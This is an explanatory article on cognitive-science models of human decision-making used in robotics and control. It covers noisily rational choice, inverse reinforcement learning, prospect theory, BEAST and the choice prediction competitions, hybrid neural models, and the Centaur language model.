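# Models of human decision-making from cognitive science in robotics and control

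## What forward and inverse models of human decisions are

A forward model of human decisions predicts what a person will do, given assumptions about what that person wants, believes and can work out. An inverse model starts from what the person did and infers the wants, beliefs or limits that would explain it. Engineers build both into robots, automated cars and other control systems that operate near people. Many of these models come from cognitive science, the study of how people perceive, reason and decide.

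A robot arm working beside someone in a kitchen has to predict the person's movements to stay out of their way. A forward model predicts those movements from the person's goal, such as where their hand will be in a second if they want tea. The controller usually isn't given the goal, so it needs an inverse model to infer it from the person's earlier movements. In practice, an inverse model contains a forward model, whether or not its designers wrote one down, because a reach towards the teapot is evidence of wanting tea only under some assumption about how people who want tea behave.

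Ho and Griffiths (2022), in *Cognitive Science as a Source of Forward and Inverse Models*, reviewed what psychology can offer for both kinds of model. They wrote for the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, whose readers know optimisation better than psychology, and argued in part that these readers would find the tools familiar: probability theory, statistical machine learning, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They aimed to show the range of existing models rather than recommend one. The review covers hybrids of psychological theory and black-box learning, as well as work on resource rationality, the view that people make the best use of limited time, attention and computation. It gives equal space to theory of mind, the human ability to attribute goals, beliefs and feelings to others.

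Theory of mind matters to an engineer because the person in the kitchen is also watching the robot arm, which creates two inverse problems. The machine has to infer what people want from what they do, and people infer the machine's goal from how it moves. When the arm swings towards the shelf, for example, they conclude that it is fetching a mug. The mathematics can be the same in both cases, but designers can choose only how the machine draws its inferences. They have to study and model how people draw theirs, then make the arm move in a way that leads people to the right conclusion.

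### Other uses of the terms, and older models

In the study of movement, "forward model" and "inverse model" have different meanings. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (Kawato and Cortese, 2021) explains that a forward model in motor control takes a motor command, such as a set of muscle tensions, and predicts the resulting movement. An inverse model takes a desired movement and computes the command that would produce it. When the inverse model's output is fed into the forward model, the predicted movement matches the desired one. The two uses are easy to confuse because the step from a goal to an action is the inverse step in motor control but the forward step in Ho and Griffiths. In *InFoRM*, de Graaf, Kloock and colleagues (2026) trained a single neural network to serve as both kinds of motor model, using the reaching movements of twelve volunteers. They designed it to also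 reconstruct the intended movement from muscle and sensory signals, a function they call recognition. Recognition is the motor-control term closest to what Ho and Griffiths mean by an inverse model.

Control engineers have an older tradition of modelling people, which goes back to the Second World War. Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna (2022) recount in *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction* that researchers who wanted better performance from pilots and bombardiers described the person as a servomechanism, a device that turns an error signal into a correction. The best-known result is the crossover model of the 1960s. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual Control Cybernetics*, write it as Hp(jω) × Hc(jω) = (ωc / jω) × e^(−jωτ), where Hp describes the person, Hc the vehicle, ω the frequency of the signal, ωc the frequency at which their combined response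 crosses over from amplifying to damping, and τ a delay. People adapt to the vehicle they are steering so that the combined response of person and vehicle stays much the same from one vehicle to another. The equation works well when the operator sees only the current error and cannot look ahead, which Mulder and colleagues regard as the exception in real steering. The later optimal control model, which Baron surveyed in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control Model*, assumes that a motivated and well-trained operator acts nearly optimally within human limits, an idea he connects to Herbert Simon's bounded rationality. Scibilia and colleagues note that it fitted data little better than its predecessors and probably had too many parameters. The inverse problem is just as old. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control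 Systems*, a report for NASA, asked what criterion a human operator might be optimising. They recognised that if the criterion can be chosen freely, any control system is optimal for something, even an unstable one.

### Rewards, plans and gambles

Most models that Ho and Griffiths review begin with a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Economists call this number utility. If a person values tea at 2 and coffee at 1, the numbers represent only how much more the person wants tea, on some scale. A forward model also needs a rule that connects these numbers to behaviour.

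Engineers describe tasks that take several steps as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Most versions add a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait. If coffee is worth 1 and within reach, tea is worth 2 but two steps away, and γ is 0.9, then the tea's discounted value is 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62, so a person who plans well will walk to the tea. The Q-value of the first step towards the tea is also 1.62, because a Q-value is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking a step and acting as well as possible from then on.

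Where chance enters, the classical rule is expected utility. Multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the largest sum:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet four consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Such a person can still be cautious. If the second $50 adds less utility than the first, they will prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100, even though the two are worth the same on average. Expected utility is still the usual standard for how people ought to choose under risk, but their actual choices depart from it in systematic ways, and prospect theory is the best-known attempt to model those departures.

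Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and a revised version in 1992. In it people distort both ingredients of expected utility. They judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo, by a value function:

v(x) = x^a for a gain, and v(x) = −λ × (−x)^a for a loss

With a below 1, each further dollar counts for less than the one before. With λ above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is loss aversion. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

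w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

With c below 1, this curve lifts small probabilities and lowers large ones. Tversky and Kahneman's typical estimates in 1992 were a = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, with c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance then carries a weight of about 0.13, and a 95% chance only about 0.79. (With many possible outcomes the 1992 version applies the curve to cumulative probabilities, but for a gamble with a single gain or a single loss the formulas work as they stand.)

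If someone can choose between $5 for sure and a 5% chance of $100, the model predicts that they will gamble, because the sure amount has a value of 5^0.88, or about 4.1, and the gamble has a value of 0.13 × 100^0.88, or about 7.6. If the choice is between $95 for sure and a 95% chance of $100, the model predicts that they will take the sure amount, which has a value of about 55, compared with 46 for the gamble. Under expected utility, a person whose utility curve always flattens out would refuse both gambles, and a person whose curve always steepens would accept both. Losses have an even larger effect. On the 1992 estimates, a person who could lose $100 on a coin flip would want to win about $274 before agreeing to play.

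Distortions of this sort can also be represented in a Markov decision process. *Human irrationality* (2021) models loss aversion as a bend in the reward function and leaves the planning unchanged. Changing the discount factor models a short-sighted person, and changing the chances of moving between states models an optimist or someone with an illusion of control. Engineers can therefore keep their existing planning software and alter one component at a time.

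### The noisily rational model

Expected utility and prospect theory each attach a value to every option. If people simply took the highest, someone who values tea at 2 and coffee at 1 would have tea every morning of their life. Real people sometimes have the coffee, and a forward model that gives this a probability of zero is in trouble the first time it happens. The usual repair is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality after the physicist whose energy formula has the same shape. People choose better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value):

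P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the modelled person picks the best action. When β = 1, tea has a weight of exp(2) = 7.39 and coffee has a weight of exp(1) = 2.72, so the person chooses tea with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. This probability rises to 95% at β = 3 and approaches 100% as β grows without limit. At β = 0, the values have no effect and the person chooses each drink with 50% probability.

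Only the difference between the values matters, so a person who values the drinks at 102 and 101 behaves like one who values them at 2 and 1. For tasks with several steps, Q-values replace the plain values, as in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024). In the kitchen where the tea is two steps away, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.62, and with β = 1 the person sets off towards the tea 65% of the time.

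*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects the main justifications for using an exponential. One comes from statistics. Among all the probability distributions that match certain features of a person's observed behaviour, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those features. Another justification is that deliberation takes effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the formula as the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has a limited amount of energy, set by β, for finding out which ones are rewarding. On that reading, a low β may reflect how little effort the person could spare for the choice rather than carelessness.

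Neither argument requires the exponential form. Random-utility models, which marketing researchers often use, add a random disturbance to each option's value and assume the person picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the noisily rational formula. Other curves give other probabilities, and it would be surprising if human hesitation followed the Gumbel distribution in particular. Convenience probably explains much of the formula's success. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats it as the standard model of human decision-making, applies it to people who compare pairs of AI outputs, and proposes varying β from one comparison to the next according to how reliable the person's answer is likely to be.

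### Running the model backwards

Bayes' rule turns a forward model into an inverse one:

P(hypothesis given behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The forward model supplies the first factor on the right. The second is the prior, which is what the system assumes about people before it sees data on the case at hand. When the hypotheses are reward functions, engineers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means computing a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour.

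Suppose the arm's controller has two hypotheses about a new person. A tea-lover values tea at 2 and coffee at 1, and a coffee-lover has the reverse values. The controller starts with a 50% probability for each and assumes β = 1. The person reaches for tea. A tea-lover would do that 73% of the time and a coffee-lover 27% of the time, so the probability that the person is a tea-lover rises to (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27), or 73%. After a second reach for tea, the likelihoods are 0.73² = 0.53 and 0.27² = 0.07, and the probability rises to 88%. A reach for coffee at that point would lower it to 73% again.

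In the inverse direction, β sets how much a single action counts as evidence, and so how fast the controller learns. Each reach for tea multiplies the odds that the person is a tea-lover by exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 3. One reach at β = 3 is enough to make the controller 95% sure, which takes three reaches at β = 1. At β = 0 the odds never change, no matter how many reaches the controller observes, because a person who chooses at random reveals nothing about what they like. If the controller assumes β is 3 when the person's true value is 1, it will be 95% sure after one reach, when the evidence warrants only 73%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, through experiments and proofs, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to learning what people want.

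Observing more choices is not enough to determine β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the values. A person with values 2 and 1 and a β of 3 makes the same choices as a person with values 6 and 3 and a β of 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the rewards are known beforehand. Many systems skip this and use the formula without β, which amounts to assuming a β of 1. That assumption is also a prior, in a wider sense than the 50% given to each hypothesis, and it is easier to overlook because it is built into the equation.

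The controller in the kitchen example also leaves out people's beliefs, because it models only what they like. If someone loves tea but wrongly believes the tea tin is empty, they reach for the coffee, and the controller raises its probability that they are a coffee-lover to 73%. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a general scheme that can represent such cases. Its forward problem is a planner, a function that takes a setting and a list of parameters and returns behaviour. The parameters can include rewards, the discount factor and mistaken beliefs about how the world works. The inverse problem is to infer the parameters from the behaviour.

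Running the planner with those recovered parameters produces what Jarrett and colleagues call a projection, which is the observed behaviour as the chosen model can express it. Fitting a model without a parameter for false beliefs to the tea tin case still gives an answer, but one that explains the behaviour entirely by taste. According to Jarrett and colleagues, the vast majority of earlier inverse methods had this limitation, because they treated the people they learned from as ideal or close to it and recovered only a single utility function.

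### Accuracy and generalisability

Ho and Griffiths say that a useful model should be accurate and generalisable. Accuracy is how closely the predictions match what people do in the situations for which there are data. Two common measures of accuracy are mean squared error and KL divergence. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between prediction and observation. If a model predicts that people will make a choice 73% of the time and they make it 60% of the time, the squared difference is 0.13², or about 0.017. KL divergence measures how far a predicted probability distribution is from the true one, and is zero when they are the same. For this example, it is about 0.04.

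Generalisability is whether a model's predictions still hold in situations that the data did not cover. For example, a table of how often one person has picked tea over coffee can predict that choice accurately with enough data, but it can't predict what the person will choose when juice is also available. The noisily rational model can make this prediction. If the person values juice at 0, then with β = 1 the model predicts tea 67% of the time, coffee 24% and juice 9%, without any observations of the person choosing among all three.

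Such predictions can also be badly wrong. If we leave out the juice and offer the same tea in a blue cup as well as a white one, the formula counts three options, two of them worth 2, and the predicted share of coffee falls from 27% to 16%. Hardly anyone would stop choosing coffee because of a second cup. The error arises because the formula fixes the ratio between the chances of any two options, whatever else is on offer, a property that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists it among the principles that the noisily rational model violates, but on the usual definition the model satisfies it exactly, while people violate it.

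The two tests often favour different kinds of model. A large neural network can match many thousands of recorded choices and then fail on a kind of choice missing from the recordings, while a short equation from psychology tends to be slightly wrong everywhere but to predict new kinds of choice better. Ho and Griffiths admit that there is no ready-made model of human behaviour for engineers to use. For the kitchen arm, a model in which people reach more often for what they like may be enough. An arm that hands over hot drinks probably also needs a model of how people weigh a small chance of being scalded.

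## Predicting which gamble people choose

Psychologists usually study how people weigh a small chance of harm by offering them gambles for money, because that lets the experimenter fix every payoff and probability. Even then, people's choices are hard to predict. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues examined 14 known ways that people depart from choosing the option with the higher average payoff, some of which have opposite effects. When students could take 3 shekels for sure or an 80% chance of 4, they at first chose the gamble 42% of the time. They made this choice for 25 rounds, and after most rounds they saw what both options had paid. In the last five rounds, they chose the gamble 65% of the time. Prospect theory can explain the first figure, because its weighting curve turns an 80% chance into about 61%, but it needs extra assumptions to explain the second.

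### The 2015 and 2018 competitions

It is fairly easy to fit a model to 14 anomalies after the fact. Erev and colleagues therefore organised the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition, in which teams predicted choices that nobody had yet observed. The organisers released the results for 90 problems, each a choice between options A and B. Other teams then submitted programs to predict the results for 60 more, which the organisers revealed only after the deadline. Thirty of the 90 problems reproduced the known anomalies. The organisers drew the rest at random from a space with 11 dimensions, which include the payoffs, their probabilities, whether the student knows those probabilities and whether the student sees the results.

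Students at two Israeli universities made 25 choices in each problem, the first five without feedback, and received the payoff of one choice drawn at random. The organisers used real money because, in a pilot study with imaginary money, more than 30% of the subjects rejected a sure zero in favour of a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 1,000 and a 90% chance of gaining 1. The programs had to predict the share of choices that went to B in each block of five rounds, and the one with the lowest mean squared error won. A second competition in 2018 used a wider range of gambles, provided 210 problems for training and 60 new ones for the test, and encouraged entries that used machine learning.

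Generic machine learning did badly on the 2015 problems. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) list a mean squared error of 0.0739 for an ordinary neural network that learned from the raw descriptions of the gambles. Taking the square root gives a typical error of 27 percentage points, compared with 9 for the winning psychological model. Ho and Griffiths attribute this to the small amount of data. A flexible network can fit 90 problems with many different patterns, and most of those patterns don't hold for new problems. A psychological model allows only a few patterns, which decades of experiments have narrowed down.

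The 12 best of the 25 entries were all variants of one theory, which the organisers had published as the baseline to beat. Seven entries that relied mainly on machine learning or similar statistical methods and three based on prospect theory finished below them.

### How BEAST works

The baseline theory is BEAST, short for Best Estimate And Sampling Tools. It has no curves for value or probability. In BEAST, people compare the average payoffs of the two options and then let a few imagined outcomes sway them. A person takes option A if

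(BEV(A) − BEV(B)) + (ST(A) − ST(B)) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of an option's average payoff, ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines for it (one to three, in the fitted model), and e is a random error.

Suppose a person must choose between 30 shekels for sure and a coin flip that wins 50 or loses 1. The flip is worth 24.5 on average, which is 5.5 less than the sure amount. The person imagines three flips, with results of 50, 50 and −1. These average 33, which is 3 more than the sure amount. With an error of −2, the total is 5.5 − 3 − 2 = 0.5, which is positive, so the person takes the sure amount. If the third imagined flip had also been 50, the total would have been −16.5 and the person would have gambled.

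The person can imagine outcomes in four ways, each of which accounts for some of the anomalies:

- An unbiased draw follows the stated probabilities or, once there is feedback, copies a remembered round. It favours the option that pays better most of the time, which keeps down the chance of immediate regret.
- A uniform draw treats every outcome as equally likely, so a 1% chance counts for as much as a 99% chance.
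- A pessimistic draw takes the worst outcome of each option. It applies only when a gain is possible and the two worst outcomes are far enough apart.
- A sign draw registers whether the outcome is a gain or a loss and ignores its size.

People use the unbiased draw more often as they get feedback. The chance that a person uses one of the other three draws is b / (b + 1 + t^θ), where t is the number of rounds with feedback so far, and b and θ vary from person to person. With b = 3 and θ = 0.5, this chance is 75% before any feedback, 60% after one round and 37.5% after sixteen.

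That shift explains why experience changes how people treat rare events. The students could take 2 shekels for sure, or a gamble with a 1% chance of 101 and otherwise 1. Both are worth 2 on average. A uniform draw gives 101 half the time, and before feedback the students chose the gamble 55% of the time. An unbiased draw almost always gives 1, and with feedback that fell to 43%. Someone who has used a robot arm for months without a spill probably comes to discount the risk of one in much the same way, even if a warning label describes it.

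BEAST also accounts for a result that no theory can explain if it values each gamble separately. When one option paid 6 and the other paid 8 on the same random event, people picked the 8 in 98% of the later choices. When the experimenters replaced the 8 with a 9 that paid only if the event did not happen, people picked the 9 in only 84%, even though a 50% chance of 9 can't be worth less than a 50% chance of 8. In the second case, people who pick the 9 see the other option win half the time. The unbiased draw reproduces the drop because it compares both options within the same round.

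Erev and colleagues admit that BEAST is complicated. Some details of the four draws are justified only by their fit to the results of the first experiments. But the model has only six parameters, and its predictions for the 60 new problems were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

### A cognitive model as a prior

BEAST has too few parameters to learn much from new data, while a neural network can learn almost anything but needs a great deal of data. Bourgin and colleagues combined the two by using BEAST to train the network before giving it any human choices. Their method has three steps.

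First, they generated new gambles by sampling about 100,000 problems from the space of the 2015 competition and about 85,000 from that of 2018. They removed duplicates and anything that overlapped with the real competition problems. Instead of collecting human answers, they used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each option in each problem. They called the two datasets synth15 and synth18.

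Second, they trained a neural network to reproduce BEAST's answers from the raw description of the gambles. The network had three layers, of 200, 275 and 100 units. After this step, it was roughly a copy of BEAST, encoded in connection weights instead of rules.

Third, they continued training the network on the real human choices from the competition, a step called fine-tuning. They used a very small learning rate, 0.000001, so that each human example changed the weights only slightly. Larger steps might have erased what the network had learned from BEAST before it learned anything reliable from so few problems.

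Bourgin and colleagues call the result a cognitive model prior. The prior is encoded in the network's starting weights. The network keeps predicting roughly what BEAST would where the human data provide little information, but its weights change where the data clearly differ from BEAST's predictions. An engineer could do the same with any cognitive model that predicts behaviour from a description of a situation.

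The table gives the mean squared errors on the test problems, multiplied by 100.

| Model | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, raw descriptions only | 7.39 | – |
| Nearest neighbours, raw descriptions only | 7.15 | – |
| Random forest, raw descriptions only | 6.13 | – |
| Support vector machine, raw descriptions only | 5.52 | – |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Random forest with inputs derived from BEAST | 0.87 | 0.68 |
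| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Ensemble that also uses BEAST's own prediction | 0.70 | – |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 | 0.48 |

On the 2015 problems, the pretrained network's error is 24% below the best earlier result. On the 2018 problems, it is 16% below the winner, which Bourgin and colleagues had also submitted, and 31% below BEAST. Comparing the first and last rows is most informative because both networks receive the same raw descriptions and human choices. Pretraining cut the error by a factor of 14.

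The smaller differences near the bottom of the table are less reliable. The competitors made their predictions without seeing the test answers, whereas the pretrained networks came after those answers were public. Bourgin and colleagues themselves warn that researchers tend to tune their models to a published test set, even unintentionally. The test sets are also small, and BEAST's error varied widely when the researchers drew repeated samples of 210 problems from a larger dataset.

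They had collected that larger dataset, choices13k, for this reason. It contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems from the synth15 collection. The judgments came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with an average of 16 workers per problem.

With these data, Bourgin and colleagues measured how much the prior helped as the number of human examples grew. They held back a fifth of the problems for testing. With 1% of the remainder, about 100 problems, the pretrained network had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for a network with random starting weights. With 4%, about 400 problems, the pretrained network's error fell to 0.0138, already slightly lower than that of a random forest trained on the entire training set. Its advantage over the network with random starting weights then shrank quickly, to 0.0009 with a quarter of the training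 problems and 0.0003 with half. With all of them, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, though the pretrained network still needed fewer passes through the data.

So this prior helped a lot with 100 problems and hardly at all with 10,000. A robotics team that can test only a few dozen people in a few dozen situations is at the low end of that range. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) applies the method to gambles described in words, using 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST for pretraining.

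### Testing theories with large networks

Ten thousand problems are also enough to test whole families of theories. Joshua Peterson, Bourgin's co-author, and several colleagues ran such a test in 2021, in work that Ho and Griffiths summarise. To apply expected utility, economists normally pick a simple curve for the utility function and fit one or two parameters. Peterson and colleagues replaced that curve with a neural network, kept the noisily rational rule for turning values into choices, and trained the network to find the curve that best predicted people's choices. They did the same for both of prospect theory's curves, one for value and one for probability.

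Each of these networks is close to the best possible version of its theory. If a network still predicts badly, the problem must be the form of the theory's equation, and a better choice of curve will not fix it.

Peterson and colleagues then removed the constraints in stages. One network could compute a gamble's value as any function of its features, but without seeing the other gamble. The least constrained network took in both gambles and produced a choice probability directly. Given the full dataset, this last network outperformed all the existing psychological theories. Each network could beat the best human-designed model of its own kind, but only with orders of magnitude more data than earlier experiments had collected.

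They also found that a more structured model, a mixture of the classic theories, matched the unconstrained network's accuracy and reached a high level of accuracy with far less data. The mixture has two utility curves and two probability curves, which a network blends according to the pair of gambles on offer. People seem to behave somewhat like expected utility maximisers in some choices and more as prospect theory describes in others.

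The success of models that consider both gambles together is a problem for control engineers, whose planning software starts from a fixed reward function. If an option's value depends on the alternative, as the pair of 8-shekel and 9-shekel gambles suggested, no fixed reward function will reproduce people's choices exactly, though one may be close enough for a particular machine.

Nobody can tell why an unconstrained network makes the predictions it does, which is a further drawback. Agrawal and colleagues, whose work Ho and Griffiths also describe, used such a network to improve a simpler model that people can interpret, a method known as scientific regret minimisation. A model's errors on raw data are a poor guide to what the model is missing, because many of them are due to chance. A choice that a powerful network also gets wrong was probably unpredictable, but if only the simpler model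 gets it wrong, there is a pattern left to find. The researcher inspects the cases that only the simpler model gets wrong, adds a feature to that model and repeats the comparison until the two perform about equally well.

Agrawal and colleagues applied this to the Moral Machine, an online survey with more than 10 million decisions about which group of pedestrians an automated car should hit when it can't avoid a collision. The features they recovered describe what people say a car should do, so they would be of little use for predicting how a driver actually swerves. But people who write or regulate a car's rules can at least read these features and dispute them.

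### Theory as an input

Bourgin's learning curve and Peterson's unconstrained network both suggest that, with enough data, psychological theory stops mattering. The organisers and winners of the 2018 competition tested this together in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019). The paper began as a preprint, and the results below come from its 2024 revision. It analyses the winning entry, BEAST-GB. GB stands for gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. For every problem, BEAST-GB receives BEAST's prediction as an input, along with features based on the same psychological ideas, such as the probability that one option will pay more than the other. The pretrained network instead starts from BEAST's answers and moves away from them.

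Plonsky and colleagues report accuracy as completeness, which is the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (error of guessing − error of the model) / (error of guessing − error of a perfect model)

Even a perfect model has some error, because the observed choice rates come from a limited sample of people. BEAST-GB was 92.6% complete on the 2018 test problems. Without BEAST's prediction among its inputs, its error more than doubled and its completeness fell to 82.8%. Even on the problems that prospect theory was built for, with known probabilities and no feedback, a version with BEAST's prediction was 90% complete, compared with 67% for a version with prospect theory's prediction.

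On choices13k, BEAST-GB trained on 176 problems had an error of 0.0111, slightly lower than the 0.0113 of Peterson's unconstrained network trained on about 9,000. Trained on all the training problems, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.00842, or 96.2% completeness. These errors exclude problems with hidden probabilities or without feedback, so they are not directly comparable with Bourgin's. With the full training set, removing BEAST's prediction made no significant difference, but removing the psychological features as well raised the error by about 9%, to 0.00915.

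Theory therefore still improved predictions at a scale where Bourgin's prior had stopped helping, probably because fine-tuning on thousands of human choices gradually overwrites starting weights, while an input remains available throughout training. The gain is modest, though, and an engineer with data on 9,000 problems could reasonably do without it.

A third dataset combines 15 experiments by different research groups, all with simple gambles and no feedback. BEAST's completeness here was only 36%, while a version of prospect theory reached 93.8%. BEAST gives average payoffs a large fixed weight, but in many of these experiments people paid little attention to them. BEAST-GB still reached 94.8%. BEAST had ranked the problems in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between its predictions and the observed rates, so the decision trees could correct the predicted rates.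 This is reassuring for anyone who must choose a theory without knowing whether it suits the task, although prospect theory alone did almost as well on these data.

Plonsky and colleagues also trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the experiments and tested it on the fifteenth. Its completeness averaged 85.3%. For gambles that appeared in more than one experiment, they compared it with simply looking up how often people chose the gamble in the other experiments. BEAST-GB had a 10% lower error than the lookup, and none of the purely psychological models beat it.

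The final version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), adds that the hybrid can help improve the theory inside it. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky) pursues the same goal more directly by rewriting BEAST as a differentiable function. The standard training method for neural networks can then fit BEAST's parameters to large datasets while the model stays readable.

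### Students in the laboratory and workers online

The original BEAST, with its parameters unchanged, was 88.9% complete on the 2018 competition but only 65.8% on choices13k. The gambles come from nearly the same space, but the participants in the competitions were students in a laboratory, while those in choices13k were online workers.

Pretrained networks have the same problem. One trained on synth15 and then on the 2015 students' choices has an error of 0.0053 on that competition's test problems and 0.0277 on the choices13k test problems, about five times as much. All the usual kinds of model do much better on the dataset they were trained on than on the other one, which is the typical sign of dataset bias, a systematic difference in how two datasets were produced.

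The difference is clearest where one option dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff and a better chance of reaching some. There is no sensible reason to refuse it. In nearly all of these problems, students chose the dominant option 84% to 100% of the time. The range for online workers was 62% to 97%.

Simple inattention could explain much of this. One can adjust the network that learned from the students by assuming that 28% of the online workers pick at random and that the rest follow the network's predictions with some extra noise, which multiplies the log-odds of each choice by 0.62. About 76% of the workers would then choose an option that 95% of the students would choose. This adjustment has only two parameters, but it cuts the network's error on the choices13k training problems from 0.0269 to 0.0149 and closes more than half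 of the gap to networks trained on choices13k itself.

The most accurate networks trained on choices13k therefore learned, in part, how often online workers guess. Peterson's mixture of theories even includes a fixed choice rate for dominant options, which fits these workers but would be too low for the students. A robot using such a model would greatly overestimate how often attentive people make an obviously bad choice, and might wait or intervene unnecessarily. The laboratory data aren't necessarily the right ones to use, though, because a person cooking dinner with the radio on may well resemble a distracted online worker more than a student paid to concentrate.

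### From average rates to one person

All of these scores measure how well a model predicts a group's average choice rate. A robot usually faces one person, and individuals can differ widely from the group average. If the average is 42%, everyone might gamble 42% of the time, or 42% of people might always gamble while the rest never do.

The figures that Erev and colleagues give for the choice between 3 shekels and an 80% chance of 4 suggest that individual students were fairly consistent in which option they chose. Each student chose five times before any feedback, and the standard deviation of their individual gambling rates was 0.42. It would have been about 0.22 if every student had the same 42% chance of gambling each time, and 0.49 if each student had stuck to one option. Assuming that each student's own rate held steady over the five rounds, a student who gambled once would gamble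 again about 80% of the time, compared with about 14% for a student who took the sure amount. Seeing one of a student's choices therefore helps predict the next one more than any refinement of the group average would.

The students repeated their previous choice 87% of the time before feedback and 83% of the time with it, but the basic version of BEAST predicts less than 65%. Its prediction is too low because each simulated person imagines new outcomes in every round. Erev and colleagues point out that if the imagined outcomes carried over from one round to the next, the simulated people would repeat their choices more often and the predicted averages would not change. The competition scored only averages, so both versions would have received the same score.

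The pretrained network and BEAST-GB also have no input for who is choosing or what that person chose last time. A robot can use their predictions as a prior for a stranger, but it then has to update that prior from the person's own choices. Across the students, a tendency to overweight rare events had almost no correlation (0.0008) with the inconsistency known as the Allais paradox, in which people favour a sure gain but drop that preference once both options are uncertain. Loss aversion had a correlation of only 0.07 with caution about a gamble that has a small chance of a very large prize. Learning how much someone dislikes losses would therefore give a robot very little information about how they will treat a long shot, and it could not use a single number for how irrational a person is to predict their behaviour across different kinds of choice.

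## Centaur, a language model trained to predict people in experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues made Centaur from a language model (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Centaur takes a written record of an experiment, including everything one participant has done so far, and gives a probability for each thing the participant might do next. Unlike BEAST-GB and the pretrained networks, it takes account of a person's earlier choices. It covers 160 experiments on topics from memory to planning.

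### Experiments written out as text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on general text, and fine-tuned it on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 participants in experiments. The researchers converted each experiment to text by hand. The experiments include slot machines with unknown payoffs, memory tests, multi-step tasks, and gambles, including choices13k.

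Each text covers one participant's whole session, giving the instructions and then the trials in order, with special brackets around each response. In one example, lottery N offers 4 points with 80% probability, lottery U offers 3 points for sure, and the participant presses U. Erev's students faced the same choice in shekels. During fine-tuning, only the tokens inside the brackets counted towards the error, so the model learned to predict responses rather than to write instructions.

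Retraining 70 billion parameters is expensive. Binz and colleagues left them all fixed and added low-rank adapters, which are small trainable parts attached to the layers of the network. A layer multiplies its input X by a large table of weights W. With an adapter, its output becomes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, L₂ expands them to the size of the layer's output, and α scales the result. If a layer has 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W contains 64 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 128,000. The adapters increased the whole model's parameter count by 0.15%. Training took about five days on one processor.

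Like Bourgin's very small learning rate, Centaur's adapters help preserve a prior, in this case whatever Llama had learned about people from general text.

### New participants and new tasks

Binz and colleagues score Centaur by negative log-likelihood. They take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each response a person made, reverse the sign, and average over all responses. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that gives 50% to each of two options scores 0.69. On average, the difference between two models' scores equals the difference between their KL divergences from people's true choice probabilities.

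For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and used it to predict the behavior of the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
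| Changed task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person did, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat those models in all but one experiment.

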